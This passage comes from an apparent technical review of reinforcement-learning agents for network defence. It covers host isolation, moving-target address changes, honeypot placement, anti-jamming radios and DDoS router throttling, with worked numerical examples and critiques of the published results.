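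The agent acts through the same rules. To isolate a host, it has the controller add switch rules that drop that host's traffic. To reroute traffic, it replaces the rules along the old path. Migrating a service takes more work, because another machine has to run the service before the controller can send clients there. Central control makes a network-wide response quick, but it also means one bad command can disconnect many hosts.

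### Isolating nodes and moving a critical server

Han and colleagues built an early defence agent of this kind for an emulated network with 32 nodes and 48 links. The attacker starts with three nodes and spreads from neighbour to neighbour towards a critical server. At each step the agent observes 80 bits, which show whether each node is compromised and whether each link is on. It has 68 possible actions: isolating and patching any of the 32 nodes, reconnecting any of them, choosing one of three locations for the server, or doing nothing.

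The reward depends on whether the server is compromised, how many nodes can still reach it and how many the attacker holds. Migration and invalid actions, such as isolating a node twice, lower the reward.

The researchers trained one agent with a variant of DQN and another with a method that, like PPO, uses a critic. Both agents saved the server by isolating four nodes. The first kept 21 nodes uncompromised and connected to the server, and the second kept 20. Neither final solution moved the server, so the experiment provides little evidence about the value of migration.

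The task was also much easier than real network defence. The agent had the full network layout, its detection system caught 90% of compromises with no false alarms, and the attacker followed fixed rules. There are only 863,040 ways to pick four of 32 nodes in order, so a computer could probably have tried them all. Han and colleagues did not compare their agents with such a search or any other non-learning method. They were mainly interested in how an attacker could corrupt the agents' training.

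A follow-up, *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability in Autonomous Computer Network Defence* (2019), used a network of 100 nodes. The agent preserved 92 of them in one setup by isolating four nodes, and 82 in another by isolating five. Some later experiments are more realistic but much smaller. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) describes one by Hughes, McLaughlin and Sezer on an emulated network of four hosts. Their agent had seven types of action, mostly for disabling hosts and network interfaces.

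### Addresses that keep changing

Moving-target defence keeps changing the features of a network that attackers rely on, such as addresses and routes, so that what they learn soon goes out of date. Li (2026), in *LLM* (the name stands for "LSTM Look-ahead Moving Target Defense", not for a language model), explains how a software-defined network can do this without altering the hosts:

1. A client looks up a server by name, and the controller supplies a temporary "virtual" address.
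2. The client sends its packets to that address. The first switch replaces the client's own real address with a virtual one.
3. The packets cross the network under virtual addresses, and the last switch restores the server's real address.

The controller can then change the virtual addresses at any frequency. *Random Host Mutation for Moving Target Defense*, by Al-Shaer, Duan and Jafarian, describes an early version that chose the addresses at random, and warns that changing them too often could interrupt services and cause delays.

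One way to reduce the interruptions is to let open connections keep their old addresses. Chakkour, Biswas and Gudla (2026), in *Resource versus Responsiveness*, tested this on an emulated campus network with 500 hosts and 19 switches, where the addresses changed every 60 seconds. Established connections survived on all three controller programs tested. For new connections, the round-trip time was about 0.13 to 0.16 milliseconds on two of the controllers but 16 milliseconds on the third, Ryu, which handles one task at a time, so new connections had to wait for the address changes to finish. Few users would notice a delay of 16 milliseconds, but Ryu also dropped a small fraction of new connections.

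Keeping old connections open lets an attacker who has already connected stay connected. Li's design limits this by making every host change its address within a set time, even if nobody seems to be scanning.

### How often to change

A small example shows the trade-off. Suppose an attacker starts one scan per hour, at a random moment, and needs S = 10 minutes to finish it. If the addresses stay the same throughout the scan, the attacker gets in and does 30 points of damage. Each change of addresses breaks connections, which counts as 2 points of damage.

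Changing the configuration every T minutes loses 120/T points per hour. The chance that a change spoils the scan is S/T if T is longer than S, and 100% otherwise.

| Minutes between changes (T) | Cost per hour | Damage prevented per hour | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 20 | 6 | 15 | 9 |
| 10 | 12 | 30 | 18 |
| 5 | 24 | 30 | 6 |
| 4 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| 2 | 60 | 30 | −30 |

The penalty for changing the configuration exceeds the benefit when the interval between changes, T, is below 4 minutes. The best interval is 10 minutes, the length of the scan, because every scan then fails and faster changes only break more connections. Above 10 minutes, both shrink in proportion, so the benefit stays 2.5 times the penalty. If each change carried a penalty of more than 5 points, no interval would be worthwhile.

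*MTD-Playground* (Farhad, Tahera and colleagues, 2026) uses much the same formula for a network that changes its routes every 10, 20 or 30 seconds. It assumes the attacker needs 3 seconds to scan and 5 to exploit what the scan found. At a 10-second interval, the attacker's information is still valid 20% of the time, and an attack that needs two such stages succeeds 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). At a 30-second interval, the two-stage attack succeeds 54% of the time.

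These success rates were calculated with the formula, not counted from successful attacks. The formula also fits address changes better than route changes, because a server that keeps its address can still be reached by a new route. The controller's processor use is more useful evidence, and it rose from 7.6% without route changes to 14.9% with changes every 10 seconds.

My example's random starting time favours the defender.

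An attacker who knows that addresses change every 20 minutes can start a 10-minute scan just after one change and finish before the next. The schedule then doesn't stop the scan, and the defender still loses 6 points per hour. *MTDSense* (2024) shows that attackers can work out the interval by analysing the traffic that follows each change. Random timing removes this advantage. If changes come every 20 minutes on average but are equally likely at any moment, the chance that one spoils a 10-minute scan is 1 − e^(−10/20), or about 39%, whenever the scan starts.

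The defender could instead change addresses only when a scan is under way. In the example, a defender who caught every scan in time would lose 2 points per hour to address changes and prevent a loss of 30, for a net benefit of 28 instead of 18. But with more than five false alarms per hour, the ten-minute schedule would be better. Some networks may have to accept the risk of false alarms. *Moving Target Defense in SDN-enabled EV Charging Network* (2026) argues that regular address changes would interrupt electric-vehicle charging sessions at every interval, causing the same disruption as the attack.

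### Learned timing against simple rules

A learning agent could improve on a fixed schedule by working out when a change is worth the disruption. Eghtesad, Vorobeychik and Laszka (2019), in *Adversarial Deep Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Moving Target Defense*, tested this with ten simulated servers. The attacker probes one server at a time, and each failed probe makes the next more likely to succeed. The defender can "reimage" a server, which erases the attacker's progress but takes the server offline for seven steps.

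The agent observes whether each server is online, when it will return if it is offline, how many probes it has received, and how long ago it was last probed and last reimaged. The reward rises with the share of servers that are online and under the defender's control. The researchers trained attackers and defenders in turn, each against the other side's current mix of strategies, until neither side improved.

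They compared the result with hand-written strategies. One reimages a random server every four steps. Another, the probe-count rule, reimages a server after more than seven probes. It also reimages a server that has not been probed for a period, because an attacker has no reason to probe a server it already controls. The table shows the defender's score, which cannot exceed about 98.

| Attacker | Random server | Probe-count rule | Learned defender |
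|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 95.8 | 98.2 | 97.5 |
| Probes the most-probed server | 67.1 | 93.0 | 87.8 |
| Probes a random server | 76.2 | 89.5 | 88.2 |
| Probes only while it holds too few servers | 81.3 | 88.8 | 87.9 |
| Learned attacker | 55.3 | 91.3 | 92.4 |

Learning clearly beat random choice, especially against the learned attacker. It beat the probe-count rule only against that attacker, and by about one point. These tests favoured the rule because the defender saw every probe, but an attacker trained specifically against the rule might have found a way round it.

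Datar and Dujardin (2025), in *Adaptive Learning for Moving Target defence*, studied a one-server version in which the defender can miss probes. They proved that the best policy against a given attacker is a threshold rule like those from KTH. However, they assume in the proof that every probe has the same chance of success, although they describe an attacker whose chance grows with each attempt.

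Learned methods have also beaten other adaptive defences, though often by less than the headline figures suggest. *How to Disturb Network Reconnaissance* (Zhang and Xu) reports that scans found at most 25% fewer hosts with learned address changes than with earlier methods. In *From Static to Adaptive Defense*, Zhou, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained agents for five simulated drones that could change their leader, message routes or radio frequency. Against an attacker who kept choosing the most damaging radio link, 94% of the drones stayed connected on average, compared with 79% under the next-best method.

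In the other five tests, Zhou and colleagues' agents performed about as well as the best alternative. The paper's headline improvement of 34.6% comes from one of those tests and is measured against the weakest method, while another method scored 100%. None of the four alternatives was a simple fixed or random schedule, so the study does not show how much the drones gained from learning when to change configuration.

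Even a well-trained agent can become predictable if it always takes the action it rates highest. *Diversifying Moving Target Defense Against Adaptive Attacks Through Factorized Diffusion* (2026) tested this in a power-grid setting, where the attacker learned from measurements taken after each change. Choosing at random among workable changes kept detection rates substantially higher than always choosing the top-rated one. A defender can therefore use a trained model to propose good changes and then pick one of them at random.

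Li's system learns to predict which addresses an attacker will scan next, so that hosts can avoid them. The model trains on recorded scans rather than rewards, so it is not reinforcement learning. Li acknowledges that nobody can predict the next target of a purely random scan.

### Placing decoys

A honeypot is a monitored decoy with no legitimate use, so any contact with it is suspicious and its alerts are more reliable than most. But *Learning Adaptive Defense Strategies* (2026) notes that defenders can run only a limited number of honeypots, so they must choose where to put them.

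In the 15-host Cyberwheel network used by Mukherjee and colleagues, the agent can add a decoy to a subnet, remove one or do nothing. Placing more decoys does not necessarily protect the network better, as they found with their "proactive" reward. Decoy placement may not need learning, since the winner of the second CAGE Challenge followed a fixed plan to place its decoys.

A fixed plan is weak against an attacker who discovers it. Suppose a network has two routes, worth 2 points and 1 point to the attacker, and the defender has one honeypot, which reduces the value of its route to zero. If the honeypot always guards the better route, the attacker takes the other and gains 1 point. If it guards the better route at random two-thirds of the time, and the other route the rest of the time, the attacker can expect two-thirds of a point from either. *Learning Adaptive Defense Strategies* describes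 earlier work by Sayed and colleagues that calculates such probabilities for larger networks. An agent trained only against scripted attackers that don't learn from its behaviour has little incentive to randomise in this way.

Decoys also have to be convincing. Attackers in Cyberwheel cannot tell a decoy from a real host, but *FOE-Dreamer* (2026) cites research by Vetterl and Clayton showing that small differences in how honeypots implement network protocols can reveal them to attackers. If an attacker picks targets at random from 15 real hosts and 5 decoys, the chance of touching at least one decoy in three attempts is about 58%. If the attacker can recognise and avoid four of the decoys, the chance falls to about 18%.

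*FOE-Dreamer* trains its agent with decoys that attackers could meet on a real network, including a fake remote-login service and a fake program that appears to grant administrator rights. The agent gathers experience in an emulated network, builds a model of how that network behaves, and practises in the model. By training on working decoys, the agent can learn how attackers react to them, which it could not do in a simulator with perfect decoys.

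## Avoiding radio jamming

A jammer is a transmitter that drowns out other radio signals. It does not have to break into a network, so isolating or restoring hosts does nothing to stop it. A receiver can decode a message only if the signal is strong enough compared with everything else on the same frequency:

SINR = signal power / (noise power + jamming power)

SINR stands for signal-to-interference-plus-noise ratio, and the message gets through if it exceeds a threshold that depends on how the radio encodes its data.

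The radio can change channel, change its power, move somewhere else or wait. *A measurement driven, 802.11 anti-jamming system* (2009) describes early proposals for most of these, including "channel surfing" after an attack and "spatial retreats". All of them have drawbacks. Extra power drains the battery and makes the radio easier to find, and waiting delays the message. Xiao, Han and colleagues (2017), in *Two-dimensional Anti-jamming Mobile Communication Based on Reinforcement Learning*, put the benefit and the costs into one reward:

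Reward = SINR − 0.2 × (transmit power) − 0.4 (if the radio changes channel) − 0.8 (if it moves)

### Kinds of jammer

A constant jammer transmits all the time on the same frequencies, so a radio with other channels can simply leave. Four other kinds are harder to avoid:

- A sweeping jammer attacks the channels in order, one or a few at a time.
- A random jammer switches channels unpredictably, or alternates between jamming and sleeping to save its battery.
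- A reactive jammer listens first and transmits only when it detects a signal. *Jamming Attacks and Anti-Jamming Strategies in Wireless Networks* (2021), a survey, cites experiments in which this cut the throughput of real Wi-Fi networks almost to zero.
- A learning jammer adjusts its attacks according to how well earlier ones worked.

Sweeping and random jammers ignore what the radio does, while reactive and learning jammers respond to it. In *How to Combat Reactive and Dynamic Jamming Attacks with Reinforcement Learning*, Sagduyu, Erpek and colleagues (2025) criticise earlier research for training agents mostly against jammers that ignore the radio. An agent trained this way never learns that its choices can affect what a jammer does next. They argue that the resulting policies fail against a jammer that adapts, though they did not test this.

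### Why trial and error suits the problem

Avoiding jamming is probably the most natural of the four proposed uses for reinforcement learning. Feedback is fast because the receiver can report after every transmission whether the data arrived. *Anti-jamming Communications Using Spectrum Waterfall* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2017) describes a radio that can change frequency every 10 milliseconds and so makes 6,000 decisions a minute. An intrusion-response agent that acts every 30 seconds, like those from KTH, would need about two days to make that many.

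An anti-jamming agent also has few actions to choose from. Liu and colleagues' agent picks one of nine frequencies, while CAGE 2 has 145 actions. A bad choice usually loses a few milliseconds of data, so a radio can keep learning while in use, which would be reckless on a company network.

Even when success is easy to measure, an agent can be trained on a bad reward. *Optimal wireless rate and power control in the presence of jammers* (2022) compares agents trained for throughput, for low energy use and for both. In one simulated test, the throughput agent beat Minstrel, a standard Wi-Fi method for choosing data rates, by over 300 megabits per second. The energy agent used the least energy, but in one test it delivered almost nothing until traffic reached 40,000 packets per second.

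### A three-channel example

Suppose a radio has three channels and a jammer attacks one of them in each time slot. A delivered packet earns 1 point and a jammed one earns 0. Changing channel subtracts 0.2 points, whether or not the packet arrives. The agent observes which channel it last used and which one the jammer last attacked. That makes nine situations with three choices in each, so Q-learning needs only 27 estimates.

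Against a jammer that sweeps the channels in order, the trained agent behaves like this:

| Slot | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jammer's channel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Radio's channel | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Reward | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 |

The agent hops only when the jammer is due on its channel, which happens every second slot, and earns an average reward of 0.9 per slot. It also has to choose the right channel. In slot 3, channels 1 and 2 are both free, and hopping to either earns 0.8. Channel 2 is the better choice because the jammer has just left it and it stays clear for two slots, whereas the jammer reaches channel 1 in the next slot. The agent can learn this because Q-learning takes later rewards into account.

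Suppose a different jammer attacks whichever channel the radio used in the previous slot. The radio is on channel 1, and the jammer has just attacked channel 1. In training, the jammer would go to channel 2 next, so the agent stays on channel 1. The jammer attacks channel 1 again, the agent sees the same situation and stays again, and from then on it loses every packet.

The table compares the long-run average rewards of three policies:

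| Policy | Sweeping jammer | Jammer that attacks the last channel used |
|---|---|---|
| Trained against the sweeping jammer | 0.90 | 0 |
| Always hops, to either of the other channels at random | 0.47 | 0.80 |
| Picks any of the three channels at random | 0.53 | 0.53 |

Picking a channel at random loses a third of the packets and changes channel two-thirds of the time, so it scores 2/3 − (0.2 × 2/3) ≈ 0.53. It is never the best policy in the table, but neither jammer can lower its score.

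### From signal readings to pictures of the spectrum

A table of estimates becomes impractical with many channels and power levels. Guoan Han, Liang Xiao and Vincent Poor applied a deep Q-network to the problem in a 2017 conference paper. According to Liu and colleagues, the network's inputs were the signal-to-interference-plus-noise ratio (SINR) and whether a licensed user was occupying the channel.

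Xiao and colleagues, a team that included all three, extended the method later that year. Their agent received the latest SINR, the radio's current hopping pattern and a history of the previous 11 slots. Its neural network had two convolutional layers, which detect local patterns and are common in image recognition, followed by two ordinary layers. The agent chose one of 17 power levels and decided whether to move, while the receiver chose the hopping pattern.

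In a simulated office with 96 channels, a random jammer and a reactive jammer, the fastest version settled on a policy after 50 slots, or half a second. The paper's percentages imply that a plain deep Q-network needed about 500 slots and Q-learning about 5 million, or 14 hours. However, the fastest version had already trained for 40,000 slots in similar scenarios. After 300 slots, its signal-to-interference-plus-noise ratio (SINR) was 24.1% higher than the plain deep Q-network's. The simulation also made moving unusually attractive, because a stationary jammer could never block the radio at its new location.

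Liu and colleagues instead gave the agent a "spectrum waterfall", a picture of the signal power at 200 frequencies over the last 200 milliseconds. A sweeping jammer appears as a diagonal stripe, whose path the network can learn to predict. They also used two convolutional and two ordinary layers, and a penalty of 20% of the data rate for each hop. The simulated jammer was 1,000 times as powerful as the radio, so the radio had to avoid it. Against a jammer on three fixed frequencies, the trained agent delivered nearly all its data. They measured improvement against the agent's early, mostly random behaviour, which is a low standard.

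Zhang, Wu and Hu (2025), in *Fast Adaptive Anti-Jamming Channel Access via Deep Q Learning*, provide a better comparison. They kept the waterfall input but also trained the network to predict the power on each of ten channels during the next hop. The reward gives the agent information only about the channel it chose, while the prediction task lets it learn from all ten. Against jammers with fixed patterns, pseudo-random hopping achieved about 65% of the maximum throughput and a standard deep Q-network achieved 97%. The new method came close to 100% with about 80% fewer training episodes.

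### Hiding from a reactive jammer

Transmitting at low power can help a radio avoid a reactive jammer. Sagduyu and colleagues simulated a jammer that attacks when the signal it receives exceeds a threshold. The threshold is 0.2 after a silent slot and 0.4 after a slot in which the jammer attacked. The jammer receives the radio's full power from one position and half from the other. The agent observes only whether the jammer hit its last transmission. A table of estimates is enough for it to choose among 101 power levels from 0 to 1.

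The agent learned to stay just below the threshold. When the jammer detected transmissions perfectly, the agent averaged about 1.83 bits per second per hertz over all of training, compared with 0.02 for a radio always at full power. This comparison favours the agent, because full power triggers the jammer every time. By the paper's formulas, a fixed power of 0.19 would never have triggered it and would have averaged 1.54, or 84% of the agent's result. The advantage of learning is that the agent did not need to be told the threshold and readjusted within a few episodes whenever the jammer moved.

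With two channels, the agent could also choose the channel and the type of modulation, which sets how many bits each symbol carries. It averaged 2.19 bits per symbol, compared with 1.11 for a radio that changed channel on a schedule.

A jammer can still disrupt a hidden radio signal if it attacks blindly when it detects nothing. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) simulated a flying jammer that does this in *Achieving Hiding and Smart Anti-Jamming Communication*. The radio can spread its signal over a wider band to make it harder to detect, but must also change frequency to avoid the blind attacks. Two smaller networks, fed by the same convolutional layers, make these decisions, one for frequency and one for spreading. They report an increase of nearly 90% in throughput.

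### Trials on real radios

The results above all come from simulations, but anti-jamming agents have also run on real radios. In *A Game-Theoretic Learning Framework for Multi-Agent Intelligent Wireless Networks* (2018), two pairs of software-defined radios, which process signals largely in software, used Q-learning to share a band with a sweeping jammer. The agents had to avoid each other's signals as well as the jammer's, and they succeeded in sending pictures. This showed that the method works on hardware, though the jammer was simple.

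*Defending against Cross-Technology Jamming in Heterogeneous IoT Systems* (2022), by Yu, Lin and colleagues, tests a deep Q-network agent on devices that use ZigBee, a low-power standard for sensors and smart-home equipment. The jammer covers four of the 16 channels at once, so it sweeps the whole band in four slots. The agent decides whether to stay on a channel or switch, and how much power to use. Goodput, the rate at which useful data arrived, was 78% with the agent, 54.1% with a random scheme and 37.6% with a passive one.

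The mathematical model behind the agent suggests that a simple rule might do as well. It gives these chances that the jammer finds the radio in the next slot:

| Clear slots so far on this channel | If the radio stays | If it hops |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 22% |
| 2 | 50% | 17% |
| 3 | 100% | 0% |

Yu and colleagues prove that with each clear slot, staying on a channel becomes less valuable and hopping becomes more valuable. The best policy is therefore to hop after a certain number of clear slots, much like the threshold rules for intrusion response. An engineer who knew how the jammer sweeps could write that rule by hand, and it would be a harder baseline for the agent to beat than the random or passive scheme.

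The later paper *Generalization of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Jammer-Resilient Frequency and Power Allocation* (2023) describes agents that chose channels and power on small software-defined radios, with tests over the air. It focuses mainly on making policies work in networks unlike those used for training. *Cooperative Mitigation against Learning-Based Reactive Jammers* (2026) used three inexpensive radios to test whether a jammer with machine-learning classifiers could detect the countermeasures, but this test did not measure how much data got through.

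Most of these systems also depend on a control link that the jammer does not attack. Liu and colleagues put the agent at the receiver, where it sends each decision to the transmitter over a "reliable control link". Zhang and colleagues use a similar link, and Yu and colleagues assume that a control channel is available when the main one fails. As a fallback, Xiao and colleagues suggest treating missing feedback as an SINR of zero. A real jammer would have good reason to attack the control link first, and the agent would then lose both its feedback and its means of coordinating a hop.

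### When the jammer learns too

Jammers can use the same methods. *PyJama* (2024) describes software that trains a simulated jammer to put its power where it does the most damage. A jammer that spread its power evenly corrupted about 7% of data blocks, while a trained one of equal power corrupted up to 90%. The trained jammers also learned to evade simple countermeasures. The training relied on a simulator that calculates how each change in the signal affects the errors, information a jammer in the field would not have.

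Zhang and colleagues let a radio and a jammer learn against each other. The jammer attacks three neighbouring channels at a time and eavesdrops on the receiver's reports. It gains a point for each transmission that fails and loses one for each that succeeds. A best response is the policy that scores highest against the opponent's current policy. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies that are best responses to each other, so neither side can gain by changing only its own policy.

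The three-channel example also has an equilibrium. Suppose the jammer knows which channel the radio used last and tries to minimise the radio's average reward. The radio picks each channel with equal probability. The jammer attacks the last-used channel 47% of the time and each of the others 27% of the time, because the 0.2 penalty for hopping gives the radio a reason to stay. Staying then earns the radio 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 on average, and hopping earns 1 − 0.27 − 0.2 = 0.53, so the radio cannot do better by changing its policy. The jammer cannot do better either, because the radio chooses its channel at random and any jamming policy will hit it a third of the time.

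The equilibrium policy is safe but falls short of the 0.9 available against a sweeping jammer. Zhang and colleagues tried to do better with a radio that learns faster than the jammer. With a sweeping jammer also active, their method's throughput was about 10% higher than both the equilibrium policy's and a standard deep Q-network's. But the learning jammer updated its policy only once for every ten updates by the radio. When the two updated equally often, throughput was 70%, compared with about 95% when the jammer's policy was frozen. Zhang and colleagues report that 70% was still well above the equilibrium policy's result. In a zero-sum game, though, a radio can beat the equilibrium only while the jammer plays below its best, and a radio in the field cannot control how fast its opponent learns.

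In other experiments, the agent ended up choosing at random. One of Liu and colleagues' jammers attacked whichever frequency the radio used most, and the agent learned to use all nine about equally. A radio can use its channels equally and still be predictable. If it cycles through them in order, a jammer that learns the order can hit every transmission. *Deep Q-Network Based Resilient Drone Communication* (Grekhov, Kharchenko and Kondratiuk, 2026) tested a jammer that predicts each hop from the one before, on 16 channels. The agent learned to hop uniformly at random, which defeats this kind of prediction. But a drone and its receiver could do the same without any training by sharing a secret pseudo-random sequence.

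Learning has more to offer when some channels are better than others, because hopping uniformly then wastes time on the bad ones. Chen and Zhou (2026), in *Model-Adaptive and Risk-Constrained Frequency Hopping Against Predictive Jammers*, simulated 12 channels of varying quality and a jammer that predicts which one the radio will prefer. They used a bandit method, a simpler form of reinforcement learning that does not plan for the effect of an action on later situations. These are the results for three learning methods:

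| Method | Useful data (megabits per second) | Transmissions jammed |
|---|---|---|
| Existing learning method | 3.24 | 17.2% |
| New method, which takes the jammer's predictions into account | 3.24 | 13.4% |
| New method with a limit on the risk in each slot | 3.10 | 10.8% |

A radio that hopped between channels uniformly at random would lose only 8.3% of its transmissions (one in 12) to this jammer, which has to choose a channel before the radio does. Tightening the risk limit made the radio almost as hard to predict as that, but cut its data rate to 2.66 megabits per second, 17% less than under a looser limit. Against a jammer that attacked at random, the new method was jammed at least as often as uniform hopping.

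The risk limit works only if the radio has the jammer's attack probability for each channel. Chen and Zhou give it these probabilities and prove that errors in them of, for example, up to 5 percentage points could push the true risk up to 5 points over the limit. They leave learned estimates of the probabilities and tests on real radios for later work.

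## Limiting denial-of-service attacks

A flooding attack resembles jamming, but it targets a server or its internet connection instead of a radio. The attacker usually controls a botnet, a large group of hijacked machines, and orders them all to send traffic to the target at once. Because the traffic comes from many machines, this is called a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack.

It is hard to block denial-of-service traffic without also blocking legitimate traffic. The network can easily stop the flood by dropping everything addressed to the server, but this cuts off every legitimate user, which is what the attacker wanted. Malialis and Kudenko (2013) point out in *Multiagent Router Throttling* that the damage comes from the total volume of traffic, so a single attack packet can look normal. Source addresses don't reliably identify attack traffic either, because attackers can forge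 them.

### Router throttling

Attack and legitimate packets have already merged by the time they get close to the server, so any limit there restricts both. Router throttling, which Yau and colleagues described in 2005, moves the limit upstream. When its load gets too high, the server signals routers several hops away to restrict the traffic addressed to it, then signals them to relax the limit when the load falls.

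Malialis and Kudenko replaced these requests with learning agents, one on each upstream router. Each agent observes only the average traffic for the server that arrived at its router over the last two seconds. It then picks one of ten actions, from dropping nothing to dropping 90% of that traffic at random. If the server is overloaded, every agent receives a reward of −1. Otherwise, they all receive the share of legitimate traffic that reached the server, a number between 0 and 1.

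Suppose a server can take 100 units of traffic. Router A carries 50 legitimate units and 10 attack units, and router B carries 10 legitimate units and 230 attack units. If both routers drop two-thirds of their traffic, 20 of the 60 legitimate units arrive. If A drops nothing and B drops 90%, the server receives 84 units, including 51 of the 60 legitimate ones, and the reward is 0.85.

Now the attack moves to A, leaving 10 attack units at B. If the routers keep the same settings, 282 units head for a server that can take 100. Assuming the overloaded link drops the excess at random, only about 18 legitimate units get through, fewer than dropping evenly would allow.

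Yau and colleagues also had a better rule than even dropping, known as AIMD (additive increase, multiplicative decrease), which gives every router the same maximum rate. The table shows how many of the 60 legitimate units each method would deliver once it had settled:

| Method | Attack mostly at B | Attack mostly at A |
|---|---|---|
| Both routers drop the same share | 20 | 20 |
| B drops 90%, A drops nothing | 51 | 18 |
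| Same maximum rate for both routers | 44 | 24 |
| Best combination of the ten drop levels | 51 | 23 |

No method works well when the attack comes through router A, because most legitimate users share that router with the attackers and they cannot be told apart by load alone. The equal-rate rule does well in both cases without training. A trained agent at A could also react when its load jumped from 60 to 280, but only if its training had included such loads.

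The learning method is a close relative of Q-learning called SARSA. Malialis and Kudenko set the discount factor to 0, which reduces the update to:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r − Q(s, a)]

Each estimate is therefore a running average of immediate rewards. With α = 0.1, if B's estimate for dropping 90% is 0.50 and the reward is 0.85, the estimate rises to 0.535. But if A explores by dropping half its traffic in the same step, only 26 legitimate units arrive. The reward is 0.43, and B's estimate falls even though B made the right choice.

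The agents trained in a simulated network with six traffic sources and 13 routers, three of which ran agents. The server could handle 8 megabits per second. Each source had a 40% chance of being an attacker, and Malialis and Kudenko drew new attackers and sending rates for each of 62,500 one-minute episodes, or about 43 days of simulated traffic in total.

They then tested the agents on six attack patterns that had not appeared in training. In all six, the agents delivered more legitimate traffic than dropping traffic evenly did. The agents matched AIMD when the flood was constant, grew steadily or came in long pulses, and did better than AIMD when the pulses were medium or short, or when some attackers pulsed while others sent constantly. AIMD adjusts its limit in steps until the server's load settles, and a pulsing attack changes before that happens. Against the shortest pulses, AIMD did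 worse than dropping traffic evenly. The learned policy goes straight to a drop level, so its advantage here is that it gets to a setting faster, not that the final setting is better.

The agents also don't need messages from the server, which may be unable to send any during an attack. Malialis later used teams of agents with their own rewards to extend the method to as many as 1,000 agents.

The simulation made the attackers easy to spot, however. Legitimate sources sent at most 1 megabit per second and attackers at least 2.5. Even six legitimate sources at full speed could not overload the server, so the agents never had to handle a surge in legitimate traffic. Malialis and Kudenko acknowledge that their method cannot handle "meek" attackers, who use many more machines, each sending no more than an ordinary user would.

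### Learned filtering in software-defined networks

In a software-defined network, one program can monitor all the traffic and set limits everywhere, so the agent does not have to rely on the load at a single router. *Deep Reinforcement Learning based Smart Mitigation of DDoS Flooding in Software-Defined Networks* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2018) was among the first papers to combine this central control with deep learning. Its system is meant to handle several kinds of flood, including SYN floods, which start connections but never complete them. The system outperformed a baseline and an existing router-throttling method in five attack scenarios.

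The agent that Akbari, Tahoun and colleagues describe in *ATMoS* observes traffic statistics and sets a maximum bandwidth for every host. Its reward combines the server's processor load with the amounts of benign and malicious traffic that get through.

Limits on individual hosts can separate users from attackers behind the same router. In the two-router example, suppose 60 legitimate users send 1 unit each and 24 attacking machines send 10 each. A limit of 1 unit per host cuts the total to 84, and all 60 legitimate units arrive, whichever router the attackers are behind. But this limit is a fixed rule that needs no learning. It also fails if the attacker uses 240 machines that send 1 unit each, or if forged addresses hide which machine sent the traffic.

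Akbari and colleagues have two main criticisms of this line of research. They consider processor load an unreliable signal because it changes for many reasons unrelated to an attack. They also argue that when the right response depends only on the current traffic, researchers are presenting supervised learning (learning from labelled examples) as reinforcement learning. The second criticism applies to Malialis and Kudenko's agents, which ignore all later rewards. Reinforcement learning still saves the designer from working out the correct drop level for every situation, but these agents don't use its main strength, which is handling delayed effects.

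The evidence was also sometimes thin. According to Akbari and colleagues, one team proposed a learned, changing limit on packets per port but used a constant one in its tests and did not report how well the method worked.

Later research is more varied. The survey *Detecting and Mitigating DDoS Attacks with AI* (2025) cites learning methods for web applications, edge devices and vehicle networks. *QoSentry* (2025) uses a double deep Q-network, a variant of DQN, to keep a service usable for legitimate users, and tests it with emulated user behaviour. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Approaches for Scalable and QoS-Preserving DDoS Mitigation* (2026) applies the same algorithm to floods from poorly secured devices on 5G networks. It argues for learning over fixed rules, which it says cope badly with changing conditions and add delay.

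The best argument for planning ahead comes from the controller. Switches refer unfamiliar packets to it, and a flood can produce a huge number of such requests. New rules for blocking the flood add to the controller's work. Jamshidi, Shahabi and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent LLM Governance for Safe Two-Timescale Reinforcement Learning in SDN-IoT Defense*, model the backlog d as:

new d = max(0, d + requests from all switches − μ)

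Here μ is the number of requests the controller can handle per step. If it can handle 1,000 per second and 20 switches each send 60 per second, the backlog grows by 200 per second and reaches 6,000 after half a minute. If the controller deals with requests in order, a new rule to drop attack traffic then has to wait about six seconds. A defender that reacts to the continuing flood by ordering more rules lengthens the delay.

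Jamshidi and colleagues gave each switch its own PPO agent, which can allow a traffic flow, raise an alert, copy the flow to a monitor, limit its rate, drop it or quarantine it. The reward penalises delay and controller overload. A safety filter can block rate limiting, dropping and quarantining when the backlog is high. Language models occasionally propose changes to the filter and the reward weights, and the system tests each change before using it.

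These changes reduced the share of episodes with a catastrophic overload from 11.6% to 2.3%. But limiting, dropping and quarantining are the only actions that hold back the flood, and the filter may block them when the flood is heaviest.

The system also scored 9.1% higher on macro-F1 than PPO without these constraints, and 15.4% higher than fixed thresholds. Macro-F1 combines missed attacks and false alarms into a score for each class, then averages the scores. It does not measure the share of legitimate traffic delivered. A defender could classify nearly every flow correctly and still block the few that carry most customer traffic, so these figures cannot be compared directly with results for router throttling.

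### The labelling problem

Calculating Malialis and Kudenko's reward requires knowing which traffic is legitimate. This information is available in the simulator, which generates the traffic, but not to a router on a live network. The agents therefore stop learning before deployment and rely on what they learned in the simulator. Malialis and Kudenko suggest that agents could later continue learning on the live network, but this would require another source for the reward.

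An operator can at least measure whether the server is overloaded. If the reward depended only on avoiding overload, a policy of dropping 90% of traffic at both routers would earn the maximum reward. In the two-router example, the server would then receive 30 units of traffic, only 6 of them legitimate.

*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cybersecurity* (Finistrella, Mariani and Zambonelli, 2025) lists freedom from "predefined labels" among the advantages of reinforcement learning. However, it also describes rewards that penalise false alarms and missed attacks. Calculating these rewards requires knowing which alarms were false, so labels are still needed for the reward, even if they are not needed in the training data.

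The obvious substitute is a detector that labels the traffic automatically. Suppose that tickets for a concert go on sale and all 240 units at router B come from real customers, but the detector labels 230 of them as an attack. The traffic at A is the same as before. The agent then compares these two policies:

| | Both routers drop two-thirds | B drops 90%, A drops nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Reward calculated from the labels | 0.33 | 0.85 |
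| True share of legitimate traffic delivered | 33% | 26% |

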